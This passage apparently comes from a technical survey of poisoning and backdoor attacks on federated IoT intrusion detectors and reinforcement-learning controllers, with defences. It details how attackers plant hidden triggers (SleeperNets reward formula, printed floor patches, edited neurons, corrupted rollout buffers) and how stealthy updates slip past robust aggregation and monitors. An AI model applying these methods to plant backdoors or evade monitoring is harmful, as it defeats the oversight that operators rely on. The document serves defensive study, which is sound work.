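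The delay is therefore justified only if someone uses it to check the readings against a source the attacker doesn't control. An operator could also keep a frozen copy of the detector alongside the one that retrains, and inspect the plant whenever their outputs start to differ. Measuring a water tank's level by hand, for example, would show within minutes whether the water level or the sensor has changed. Real changes would also trigger inspections, so a plant that changes often would need many.

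## Poisoned updates in models shared by many devices

Federated learning lets many homes train a shared intrusion detector without pooling their traffic, although bad data on a few devices can affect all the others. A smart plug sends so little traffic that a detector trained in a single home would take a long time to learn what is normal. Pooling traffic from many homes would solve that problem but reveal the residents' habits to whoever runs the server.

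### One round of training

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) studies a detector of this kind called DÏoT. Each home's Wi-Fi router also serves as a security gateway, so it can monitor the traffic of every device. For each type of device, a neural network learns the usual sequences of data packets, and the gateway raises an alarm when a sequence differs too much from them.

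At the start of a round, the server sends the current network to all gateways. Each gateway trains its copy on the traffic it has recorded at home and sends back the new parameters. The server then averages them:

G = Σ nᵢ Wᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here Wᵢ stands for the parameters from gateway i and nᵢ for the number of data points it trained on. The average, G, is the starting point for the next round. A gateway's update is the difference between the parameters it received and those it sent back.

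The server can't check the traffic behind an update, because the traffic never leaves the home. It can't reconstruct the traffic from the parameters either, since many different recordings can lead to almost the same parameters. However, *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) estimated the mix of traffic at each site from its updates alone, and the estimates correlated strongly with the true mix (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match). Because updates can reveal such information, some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of all updates. This protects the residents' privacy but prevents the server from checking individual updates.

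### Malware that the detector learned to accept

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker controls ordinary devices behind some of the gateways, but not the gateways themselves. These devices mix a little malware traffic into their normal traffic. The gateway records both and trains on them as normal, so the shared detector gradually learns to accept the malware, much as the water-plant detector learned to accept false readings. This creates a backdoor triggered by the malware traffic.

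The researchers used normal traffic from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office, and attack traffic from five devices infected with the Mirai malware. On average, the attacker could add malicious packets equal to about 37% of the normal traffic before triggering the existing detector.

In the main test, the researchers split the traffic from one type of device among 100 simulated gateways. When 20 gateways had a compromised device and the malicious traffic equalled 35% of the normal traffic, the shared detector accepted all of the malware. It still accepted all normal traffic, so residents would have seen no extra false alarms. The attack was less successful when it reached 5% of the gateways or fewer.

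A detector that never raised an alarm would score the same on both measures, so the test doesn't show whether the poisoned detector could still recognise other kinds of attack.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried two defences. One sorted the gateways' models into two groups by their distances from one another and discarded the smaller. With 25 of 100 gateways affected, it removed the poisoned models when malicious traffic equalled 30% of normal traffic. At 20%, the poisoned models were too similar to the honest ones, and after three rounds the detector accepted all the malware.

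The other defence scaled down large updates and added random noise to the average. The attack still succeeded completely after four rounds, even with the most noise tested, while the detector began to flag 5.8% of normal traffic as malicious. The researchers suggest that gateways filter their own training data, because only the gateways can see it.

### Checking updates without reading them

Aljumaily and colleagues (2026) tested whether servers can check updates while keeping them secret. They simulated ten oilfield sites with Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of industrial IoT traffic, and trained a shared detector to sort the traffic into 15 classes. The mix of traffic differed from site to site.

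Each site splits its update into two parts and sends them to two separate servers. For example, it could split the value 0.10 into 7.35 and −7.25. Neither part reveals the value, but the servers can jointly calculate whether the update u passes two tests:

‖u‖ ≤ 3.5 ‖r‖ and cos(u, r) ≥ τ

Here r is an update that the servers calculate from their own small set of clean data. The first test limits the size of u. The second compares the directions of u and r, and its threshold τ can be set low enough to admit honest sites with unusual traffic. The servers learn only whether u passed.

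In a trial without attacks, the largest honest update was 2.07 times as long as r, so the limit of 3.5 leaves honest sites some room. However, if three of ten sites send the largest permitted update in the same direction, they can move the average by 3 × 3.5 / 10 = 1.05 times the length of r. If the servers also scale every accepted update down to at most the length of r, those three sites can move the average by only 0.3 times that length.

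The researchers scored the detector by averaging its F1 score over the 15 classes, so that rare attacks counted as much as common ones. Without an attack, it scored 0.708, compared with 0.706 for plain averaging. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, it scored 0.696, compared with 0.091 for plain averaging. Against attackers who controlled 30% of the sites and adapted to the tests, the method with scaling scored 0.641 and plain averaging scored 0.046.

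The defence needed the clean data. When the servers instead used the previous round's average as r, the attackers could steer r until the tests accepted their updates and rejected honest ones, and the score fell to 0.012. Backdoors still passed the tests, so this defence might not stop an attack like the one on DÏoT. The experiment also omitted several of the cryptographic steps, which were assumed to work perfectly.

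### Controllers that share a policy

In federated reinforcement learning, each device trains a policy in its own surroundings and a server combines the policies. If homes shared a heating policy this way, a false reward in one home would change that home's controller and the update it sends to the server, and so change the heating in every other home.

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker could simply buy a participating device and feed its sensors false signals. Their simulated attacker calculates how the learner's objective J depends on each reward, and changes the rewards in the direction that lowers J fastest:

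r′ = r − ε ∇J / ‖∇J‖

The budget ε is the Euclidean size of the change in each local training step. The attacker doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or see what the other devices send.

Many controllers also train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from each state, and share it with the server. The attacker then trains two critics: one on the false rewards, which it sends to the server, and a private one on the true rewards, which it uses to calculate which changes will do the most harm. This worked better than using a single critic for both purposes.

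With ε = 1, one hostile device lowered the shared policy's reward in systems of three or four devices, on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. With ε = 100, one hostile device was enough to lower the reward in a system of 100. When the pole-balancing system grew from four to 100 devices with ε kept at 1, the same proportion of hostile devices was enough at every size. Adding devices therefore doesn't protect the system if the attacker compromises the same share of them. The paper shows the size of the losses only in graphs.

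As a defence, Ma and colleagues had the server test each policy and weight it by its average reward divided by the sum of all the average rewards. In tests with two devices, this often helped, but the policy still did worse than with clean training and remained vulnerable on a more complex task with a running robot. The formula also works only with positive rewards, and in the heating example all rewards are zero or negative. If a good policy scored −10 and a poisoned one −40, their weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, so the poisoned policy would dominate.

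FedPG-BR, a rule designed specifically for federated reinforcement learning, keeps only updates that are similar to the median in size and direction, and combines them with an update from the server's own trials. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces an attack on this rule that turns the combined update as far as possible from its original direction instead of making it larger. With nine hostile devices out of 30, the reward for balancing the pole fell from 500 to 101.4.

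That attacker knew every device's update. In a more realistic test, the attacker knew only the updates of the hostile devices, and the attack still cut the reward by about half, to 242.6. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) likewise assumes in its benchmark that attackers can't see honest updates unless the deployment makes such access plausible. It also assumes that the server selects attackers at random for each round, like any other device.

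Fang and colleagues propose dividing the devices into groups, training a separate policy in each and letting the policies vote on every action. With five groups and a robust rule such as FedPG-BR inside each, the reward returned to 500. As in COPA, hostile devices provably can't change the vote if there are fewer of them than half the winning action's lead in votes.

Five groups can give a lead of at most five votes, so the proof covers at most two hostile devices, while the experiment had nine. The good result therefore depended mainly on the robust rule inside each group, and groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable.

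For continuous actions, such as opening a valve, the system takes the geometric median, which is the action with the smallest total distance to those the groups propose. If f of K groups are hostile, the chosen action can move by at most

2w (K − f) / (K − 2f)

where w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the chosen action before the attack. If five groups propose valve openings within 2 percentage points of the chosen one, two hostile groups can move it by at most 12 points.

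Voting can also protect an intrusion detector. In *BRFID* (2026), three participants contributed 100 decision trees each, and one participant trained on false labels. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points because the other participants' 200 trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. The test used general network traffic, not IoT data, and two hostile participants would have had a majority of the votes.

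### Extreme updates and plausible ones

If nine devices send an update of 0.10 for one parameter and a tenth sends 5.0, the mean is 0.59, almost six times the honest value. The median is 0.10, as is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

Krum, a distance-based rule, chooses the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours, which again gives 0.10. Clipping limits the size of each update. A limit of 0.20 reduces the extreme value to 0.20 and the mean to 0.11.

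An attacker with several devices can shift the combined update without sending extreme values. Suppose seven honest devices send 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, which average 0.10, and three hostile devices each send 0.14. The mean of all ten updates is 0.112. The trimmed mean is 0.125 if the server drops three values at each end, and the median is 0.13. Krum selects 0.14 because the four updates with that value are at zero distance from each other.

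All the robust rules therefore do worse than the plain mean in this case, because they exclude the low honest values that would have balanced the false ones. Clipping changes nothing, since every value is below the limit. The bias is small in one round, but the attackers can repeat it in the next.

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) reports the same order in an image-classification experiment. Ten devices held different mixes of images, and three were hostile. In the stealthy attack, the hostile devices shifted their updates slightly but stayed within the spread of the honest devices' updates. In the other two attacks, they reversed their updates or replaced them with large random noise. The table gives the shared model's accuracy. Multi-Krum works like Krum but keeps several updates.

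| Rule | Stealthy attack | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Guessing among ten types of image is right about 10% of the time, so random noise made the mean useless. The trimmed mean also failed under this noise, as it does when too many extreme values survive the trimming. In the first example, if two devices sent 5.0 and the server dropped only one value at each end, the trimmed mean would be 0.71.

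FedTether measures how far each update is from the median and reduces the weight of only those that are much further away than is typical. If no update is that far away, the result is the same as the plain mean. Under the stealthy attack, FedTether did as well as the mean because it kept the honest devices, not because it removed the hostile ones. With four hostile devices instead of three, its accuracy fell to 56.6%. Al-Masri didn't test attackers who cooperate to shift the median or who adapt to the rule.

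### Unusual homes

Suppose all ten homes are honest, and nine send 0.10 while one sends 0.40 because its residents work at night. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0.10, so the unusual home has no influence on the model. If its cameras upload video at noon while the residents sleep, the shared detector may keep raising false alarms about it. A rule that uses only this number cannot distinguish the home from an attacker that also sends 0.40.

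The rules make different assumptions about how many devices are honest and how similar their data are:

| Rule | Honest devices | Similarity of honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | More than half | Most honest values must be close together |
| Trimmed mean | No more hostile devices than values dropped at each end | Honest extremes must be unimportant |
| Krum and multi-Krum | More than half, with the number of hostile devices known | Honest updates must be closer to one another than hostile ones are |
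| Clipping | No fixed minimum, but the harm grows with the hostile share | Updates may point in different directions but should have similar sizes |

The median and the trimmed mean can tolerate up to 50% hostile participants under certain attack models, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026). But in the stealthy attack, 30% was enough to do serious harm because the honest devices had very different data.

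An operator also rarely knows the number of hostile devices. *PoCQ* (2026) notes that Krum and the trimmed mean both need this number, and gives them the true value in its tests. Even a correct total may not help if only some devices take part in each round. Al-Masri selected 20 devices at random each round from a pool of 50, of which 15 were hostile, so the number of attackers varied between rounds. Under the stealthy attack, Multi-Krum reached only 22.5% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the plain mean.

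Good overall accuracy can hide the exclusion of unusual sites. In the oilfield test with 30% hostile sites, multi-Krum scored 0.052 higher than the method by Aljumaily and colleagues, but it systematically excluded honest sites with atypical traffic. The other method avoided this if its size limit was suitable. An operator who looked only at the average score would choose multi-Krum and leave some sites with a detector that had learned nothing from their traffic.

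The operator could instead train separate models for groups of similar homes, such as those whose residents work at night. The honest updates in each group would then be more alike, which would make the median and Krum more reliable. But smaller groups are easier to take over, since an attacker needs only three homes in a group of five to control the median.

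## Hidden triggers planted in a policy during training

The malware attack on DÏoT planted a backdoor in a shared detector. An attacker can also plant one in a controller, which then works normally until the trigger appears.

### One policy, two behaviours

A single set of parameters can hold both the normal behaviour and the planted one. Suppose a heating controller reads the room temperature T and the indoor humidity h, calculates

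score = T − 20 + 50 × max(0, h − 98)

and turns the heater off when the score is above zero. Indoor humidity is normally below 70%, so the last term is zero and the controller heats whenever the room is colder than 20 °C. If someone sends it a humidity reading of 99%, the last term becomes 50. At 5 °C the score is then 35, and the heater stays off.

Many neural networks consist largely of terms that are zero for some inputs and active for others. A network with thousands of these terms can easily contain one that stays at zero in normal operation until a trigger appears, and an engineer can't find it by reading the parameters.

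Performance tests miss the triggered behaviour because they rarely contain the trigger. If a humidity reading of 99% occurs by chance once in a million hours, a test of 10,000 hours has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, a single cold hour would hardly change the average. The drift measure W(s) has the same weakness.

### From fixed false rewards to a guarantee

TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues introduced in 2019, was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. According to *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker adds the trigger to some of the images that an Atari-playing learner receives during training, and replaces the reward for those steps with +1 if the learner takes the attacker's target action and −1 if it doesn't. A later attack, BadRL, adds the trigger only in states where the target action does the most harm. To find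 those states, the attacker needs full access to the victim's task, which a company would probably keep private.

Some triggers are situations the controller encounters rather than marks added to its input. In *Execute Order 66* (2022), Foley and colleagues made an agent fail in a chosen state of an Atari game by slightly changing a small share of the training images, without altering the rewards. In *Stop-and-Go* (2021), Wang, Sarkar and colleagues planted a backdoor in a controller that reduces congestion by setting the speed of an automated car. The trigger was a certain combination of speeds and distances among the surrounding cars, which another driver could produce on the road without tampering with any sensors.

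Rathbun and colleagues prove that fixed false rewards like TrojDRL's, however large, can't work for every task. One reason is that the learner also takes later rewards into account. Suppose the trigger appears in a cold room, the target action is "off", and the false rewards make the immediate reward for "off" 2 higher than for heating. If heating leads to a state worth 5 more, its later advantage at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the learner keeps heating.

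Fixed rewards can also spoil the policy's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot has learned the target action, and the trigger appears in 10% of its training steps. The robot then collects an extra reward of 0.1 per step on average. If the penalty for each step is only 0.05, a longer route brings more total reward than a short one, and the robot's owner may notice the detours.

SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the false rewards to the situation. The attacker waits until an episode has finished and uses the recorded rewards to estimate how much each state was worth. In a triggered state, the idealised false reward is

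r′ = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The learner judges an action by its reward plus γ V(s′), so the two terms cancel, much as the added terms do in reward shaping. If the next state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward for the target action is 1 − 9 = −8, and the action's total value is −8 + 9 = 1. Any other action has a total value of 0, no matter what follows it.

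A second correction changes the reward for the step before the trigger so that the learner values that step as if the trigger had not appeared. The optimal policy for the altered task therefore always takes the target action in triggered states and acts optimally for the original task in all other states. Training the learner more thoroughly on the altered data brings it closer to the attacker's goal.

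The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the values exactly. It also describes the best possible policy, which a real learner may not reach. Rathbun and colleagues therefore tested the attack in six simulated tasks. The table gives the average probability that the policy took the target action when the trigger was present.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
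|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a highway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Driving a robot car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Trading Bitcoin | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

Policies with a SleeperNets backdoor earned at least 96.5% as much reward as clean policies in every task, while TrojDRL cut the reward in car racing to 26.6% of the clean level. The comparison used versions of the older attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, that could not alter the learner's actions, and it gave BadRL a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. Both might do better without these restrictions.

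Rathbun and colleagues report success with less than 0.05% of the training data poisoned. They reached the lowest rates, 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading, by poisoning only while the trigger still failed some of the time. In a training run of ten million steps, 0.001% is 100 steps. In a separate comparison on highway merging, however, the attack needed 0.25% to succeed more than 95% of the time.

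The attacker also needs access to the computer on which the policy trains. The false rewards can be conspicuous. A filter like the one Tashman and Cherkaoui built for their radio surface would catch a reward of −8 among rewards between 0 and 1. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because their formula does not limit the size of the change.

### A printed patch on a robot's route

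An attacker may control everything a policy receives in a simulated game, but a real robot usually has several sensors, and the attacker may be able to influence only one. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, using a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles in all directions. Its policy received an 84 × 84 pixel colour image and 36 distances, and chose how fast to drive and turn. The robot had to reach a goal in a room with fixed obstacles within a time limit.

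The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor. It changes part of the camera image but not the laser distances, which depend on where the robot is. This makes the trigger less reliable. For example, if the patch mostly appeared in training when a wall was two metres away, the policy may learn to respond to that combination and ignore the patch when the wall is half a metre away.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy with many different patches. They generated the patches with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and randomly varied their size, brightness and contrast to imitate what a real camera might record. They added patches to 5% of the training steps, choosing those where the result was much better or worse than predicted, because these steps influence learning most.

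The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on the physical robot with a printed patch on its route. Depending on the version, the patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop, or drive straight towards an obstacle. The researchers tested policies trained with PPO, the method used for the Cologne traffic controller, and with its predecessor, TRPO.

| Attack | Reached the goal without a patch (PPO / TRPO) | Obeyed the patch (PPO / TRPO) |
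|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% / 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% / 82.5% | 34.5% / 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% / 88.2% | 57.0% / 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% / 87.9% | 21.3% / 11.9% |
| Varied patches | 89.1% / 90.7% | 83.5% / 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which never failed in the six simulated tasks, did worst on the robot. The new attack succeeded most of the time and barely affected normal driving. Its success rate against the PPO policy was 83.5%. This fell to 43.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, to 56.7% when they left out the imitated camera effects, and to 51.6% when they poisoned randomly chosen steps. Poisoning 15% of the steps raised it to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of ordinary runs, so an owner would be more likely to notice a problem.

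The researchers attribute the failure of the older attacks to the changing laser readings. But the angle and lighting of the patch also change as the robot moves, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment on a robot with only a camera. The results therefore show that triggers from simulation can fail on a real robot, but not how much of the protection came from the laser sensor.

The comparison between attacks is also slightly unequal. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add patches to the training data. But their method trains the policy directly to drive at the attacker's chosen speed and turning rate whenever a patch is present, which requires control of the training procedure. This extra access can't explain the whole advantage, because the same method with a single fixed patch did worse than BadRL.

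They don't report how many runs these percentages are based on. With 100 runs, chance alone would typically shift a 90% success rate by about three percentage points, so the small differences in normal driving may mean little. They also didn't test any defence.

### Backdoors from software components and edited models

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the victim's training computer. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) studied two ways to do this, both of which exploit developers' habit of downloading software and finished models from public collections.

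The first, TrojanentRL, hides the attack in a rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores recent experience until the learner uses it. When the altered buffer detects the trigger, it changes the data the learner receives. Every policy trained with this software can acquire the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives even complete retraining, because the new policy learns from the same corrupted buffer. Retraining with a clean copy of the buffer should remove it.

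The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits a trained policy and requires no training data. The attacker changes one neuron in each layer of the network. The neuron in the first layer takes input only from the trigger area and becomes active only when that area closely matches the trigger, like the humidity term in the heating example. The changed neurons in later layers amplify its signal until it determines the action.

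The editing removes whatever the chosen neurons did before, so it can reduce normal performance. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for a simple network, and the limit is lower when the neurons had little influence. The table shows the range of results for both attacks in six Atari games.

| Measure | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal performance kept without the trigger | 75.8–100% | 85.2–100% |
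| Score lost with the trigger | 40.8–100% | 73.4–100% |
| Target action taken with the trigger | 23.5–100% | 99.25–100% |

TrojanentRL could do harm even when the policy rarely took the target action. In Space Invaders, the policy took that action only 23.5% of the time but lost 77.9% of its score. In Seaquest, the same attack lowered the policy's normal performance by about a quarter, and a careful buyer could have noticed the drop by comparing the policy's score with a published result.

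Vyas and colleagues also tested InfrectroRL against BIRD and SHINE, two defences designed to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to resist it. In Breakout, a policy with a TrojDRL backdoor scored 330 after SHINE and 275 after BIRD. A policy with an InfrectroRL backdoor scored 5 after SHINE and 16.9 after BIRD. Both defences are built on the assumption that the attacker poisoned the training, so they may be poorly suited to a policy that someone edited afterwards.

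### What a defender needs to know

The defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) looks for unusual activity inside the policy's network. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the policy's action probabilities. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger in a simulator.

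| Defence | Access to the policy | Clean records needed | Simulator needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based detection | Values inside the network | Yes | No |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Yes | No |
| Plan2Cleanse | Inputs and chosen actions | No | Yes |

### Triggers that look normal

An earlier defence, which Bharti and colleagues published in 2022, cleans each image before the policy receives it. It keeps the patterns of variation that occur in clean images and removes everything else. In the game Breakout, the defence removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen.

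Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis then used a missing tile as the trigger. A gap in the wall looks normal in Breakout, although the rules of the game make this particular gap practically impossible. The filter left the gap in place, and the backdoor kept working. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the policy had taken.

Their own method uses the network's activations, the intermediate values it calculates between input and action. They tested it in a grid world where an agent has to cross a river of lava through a gap. The trigger, a cross formed by the river and a few extra lava squares, made the agent walk into the lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time. But the backdoored agent's activations differed clearly between episodes with the trigger and episodes in which the agent could see the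 goal.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of 64 neurons during 10,000 clean episodes to recognise abnormal values. The classifiers detected up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, they would raise about 30 false alarms and at most one real alarm per 1,000 episodes. Each alarm would require a switch to a fallback, so even a 3% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance.

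The missing tile defeated the filter because the attacker had taken the filter into account. The lava trigger was also meant to look normal, but only in the image. An attacker who controls the training could try to keep the activations normal as well, and the 92% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would perform against such an attack.

### Monitoring the actions

BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and looks for its effect on the policy's choices. Yu and colleagues observed that backdoored policies have slightly unusual action probabilities even when the trigger is absent, because training pulled them in two directions. At each step, the system calculates

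D = ½ Σ [ (p(a) − μ(a)) / σ(a) ]²

where p(a) is the current probability of action a, μ(a) and σ(a) are its mean and standard deviation during clean operation, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose a heating controller normally chooses "on" with an average probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A probability of 0.6 gives D = ½ × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25, and a probability of 0.9 gives D = ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4.

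A step counts as suspicious if D is higher than in 95% of clean steps. After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing each action with a probability of one half. The replacement is the action most common at the same point in clean episodes. The table compares average scores when the trigger was present. The last column gives the share of wins in a contest between two simulated human-like figures, where the opponent's movements are the trigger.

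| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 114 | 2.1 | 18.3% |
| Image filter by Bharti and colleagues | 221 | 429 | – | – |
| BIRD | 404 | 653 | – | 43.6% |
| SHINE | 571 | 952 | 17.9 | 47.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 518 | 783 | 18.2 | 47.8% |
| None, and no trigger present | 445 | 722 | 16.9 | 48.7% |

SHINE did better in two of the games, but BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes for a set of four tasks, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE. BehaviorGuard also did better against attacks designed to look less suspicious. Against one that limits the size of the false rewards, it recovered all of the lost performance, while SHINE recovered 72% and BIRD 64%.

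SHINE's results also call for some caution because Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance, even after using its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author.

How well BehaviorGuard works depends heavily on the task, because it compares each action probability with an overall average rather than with what is normal in the current state. If a controller is always certain and heats half of the time, the probability of "on" is always either 0 or 1. Its mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, and D is exactly 1 at every step. A backdoor that turned the heater off on the coldest nights would leave D unchanged. The measure can only work if the attack produces probabilities that are unusual for the policy as a whole.

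The replacement actions have a similar limitation because BehaviorGuard selects them by the step number alone. This may work in a game that always starts in the same way. In a building, it could turn on the heating at five on a warm morning because the controller usually does so at that hour. The rule about five suspicious steps also lets the first four wrong actions through, which may be enough to drive a robot into a wall.

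Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may need new clean records when conditions change, for example after a policy update. They leave attackers who deliberately keep D low to future work.

### Searching for the trigger in advance

Plan2Cleanse tries to activate a policy's backdoor before deployment. It is designed mainly for triggers that span several steps, such as a sequence of movements by an opponent. Chen and colleagues treat the search for the trigger like a game in which the defender plays the opponent and tries to make the policy fail.

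Even with only ten possible movements per step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, which is too many to try. Plan2Cleanse therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in programs that play Go. It simulates some sequences, records how much reward the policy loses, and devotes more of its remaining attempts to variations of the most damaging ones. It then replays the best candidates to check that they reliably cause the failure.

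The researchers planted backdoors in a controller for a mobile phone network and in two kinds of simulated robot, one human-like and one ant-shaped, that race against an opponent. The network backdoors differed in how often they responded to their trigger. The table shows the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse, an older method, trains a second policy to find triggers.

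| Target | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Human-like robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies, so a positive result is strong evidence of a backdoor. A negative result is weaker evidence, since about a quarter of the searches missed the backdoor that rarely responded. Repeating the search helps. Two independent searches would both miss that backdoor only 7% of the time, but repeated searches probably aren't fully independent, because some backdoors are harder to find than others.

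Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy during operation. When the opponent's movement resembles part of a known trigger, it simulates several alternatives to the policy's action and chooses the one with the best predicted result. This raised the human-like robot's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. A clean policy won only 47.0%, so some of the improvement must have come from the planning rather than from removing the backdoor. The ant robot won more often with PolicyCleanse (40.3%) than with Plan2Cleanse (31.3%).

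Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots and about 50 for the phone network. Those 50 steps take 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that kind of controller. A heating controller that decides once an hour would have plenty of time, but its owner would need a simulator of the building.

The simulator also has to include the trigger. A search that varies only an opponent's movements would never find a printed patch on the floor. For images, Chen and colleagues use a different version of the search, which covers one part of the picture at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes. This reveals a trigger only if the attacker has already put it in the picture.

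Chen and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the search. Such attackers could choose a longer trigger or one that rarely works, although an unreliable backdoor is less useful. They could also delay the harm. The search looked ten steps ahead for the human-like robot and 60 for the ant, so it might miss a backdoor that takes longer to cause a failure.

### Checking where a policy came from

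Some backdoors are easier to stop by checking the model file than by testing the policy. A publisher can release a model with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone has edited the model with InfrectroRL and uploaded it again under a similar name, a buyer will notice by comparing the file's checksum with the published one.

Comparing checksums doesn't help if the publisher trained the policy on poisoned data or with a corrupted component, because the backdoor was already in the file when the publisher calculated the checksum. Preventing this requires protecting the training itself. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems that are harder for an attacker to reach, and a developer can also check software components before installing them there. A buyer can't take either step once the policy is trained, and has to rely on the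 publisher's records or train a new one.

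## Operating limits, fallback and official requirements

A buyer can check the origin of a finished policy once, but a controller that retrains during operation produces a new policy every month or even every night. Its operator therefore needs a routine that checks each update, limits the harm a bad update can do and can restore an earlier policy.

### One update on its way into the building

Suppose one policy controls the heating in 40 flats and is retrained at the end of each month. In early January, a technician replaces the thermometers in ten flats with new ones that read 2 °C too high. The new policy proposed at the end of the month heats less in the early morning.

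The controller learned from authenticated readings. Each thermometer uses a secret key to sign every reading together with the time, and the server rejects readings with a wrong signature or an old timestamp. This stops an intruder from sending readings in a thermometer's name, altering them on the way or replaying old ones. It doesn't prevent the error in this example, because the new thermometers correctly sign their false readings. The server would also accept readings from a hacked thermometer or one that someone warms with a hair dryer.

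Data provenance is a record of where each reading came from, including the device, its model, its last calibration and any later change to the data. A checksum calculated when the reading arrives can reveal later edits to the archive, such as the altered rewards in the attack by Ma and colleagues. Once someone discovers that the new thermometers are wrong, the operator can use provenance to find and delete every reading from that thermometer model, but provenance doesn't reveal the fault itself.

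The record should also show whether the equipment carried out each command. Mulayim and colleagues warn that a network fault can stop a command from reaching the heating. If the log still lists the command as executed, the learner wrongly attributes what happens next to that command. In the earlier Q-table, the estimates at 20 °C were −3.2 for "on" and −3.35 for "off". Suppose the controller chooses "on", the command gets lost, and the room cools to 18 °C. The estimate for "on" becomes −3.2 + 0.1 × [−2 + 0.9 × (−5) + 3.2] = −3.53, so a single lost command makes "off" look better. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and training only on commands that took effect. In the Indiana house, similar faults in outside connections or measuring equipment interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total.

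Next, the operator tests the proposed policy in a simulation of the building, using readings that a technician has verified and that never enter the training data. The test can catch a policy that has learned from bad data, in this case because the policy leaves the simulated flats too cold in the morning. If the operator had instead held back a random fifth of January's readings, the test set would contain the same 2 °C error and the policy would probably pass.

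A good score on clean data isn't evidence of security. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, attacks became more successful as the control model became more accurate.

The operator also compares the new policy with the previous one, using the drift measure W(s). If the probability of heating at 20 °C at six in the morning has dropped from 0.9 to 0.2, W is 0.7 for that state, and someone should find out why. This comparison catches sudden changes that an average score might hide, but it can miss slow ones. If a controller retrains every night and W is 0.02 between consecutive versions, every update passes a limit of 0.05, but the total change can reach 0.6 after 30 nights. The operator should also compare each update with a version that someone approved months ago, although a backdoor can still pass both comparisons.

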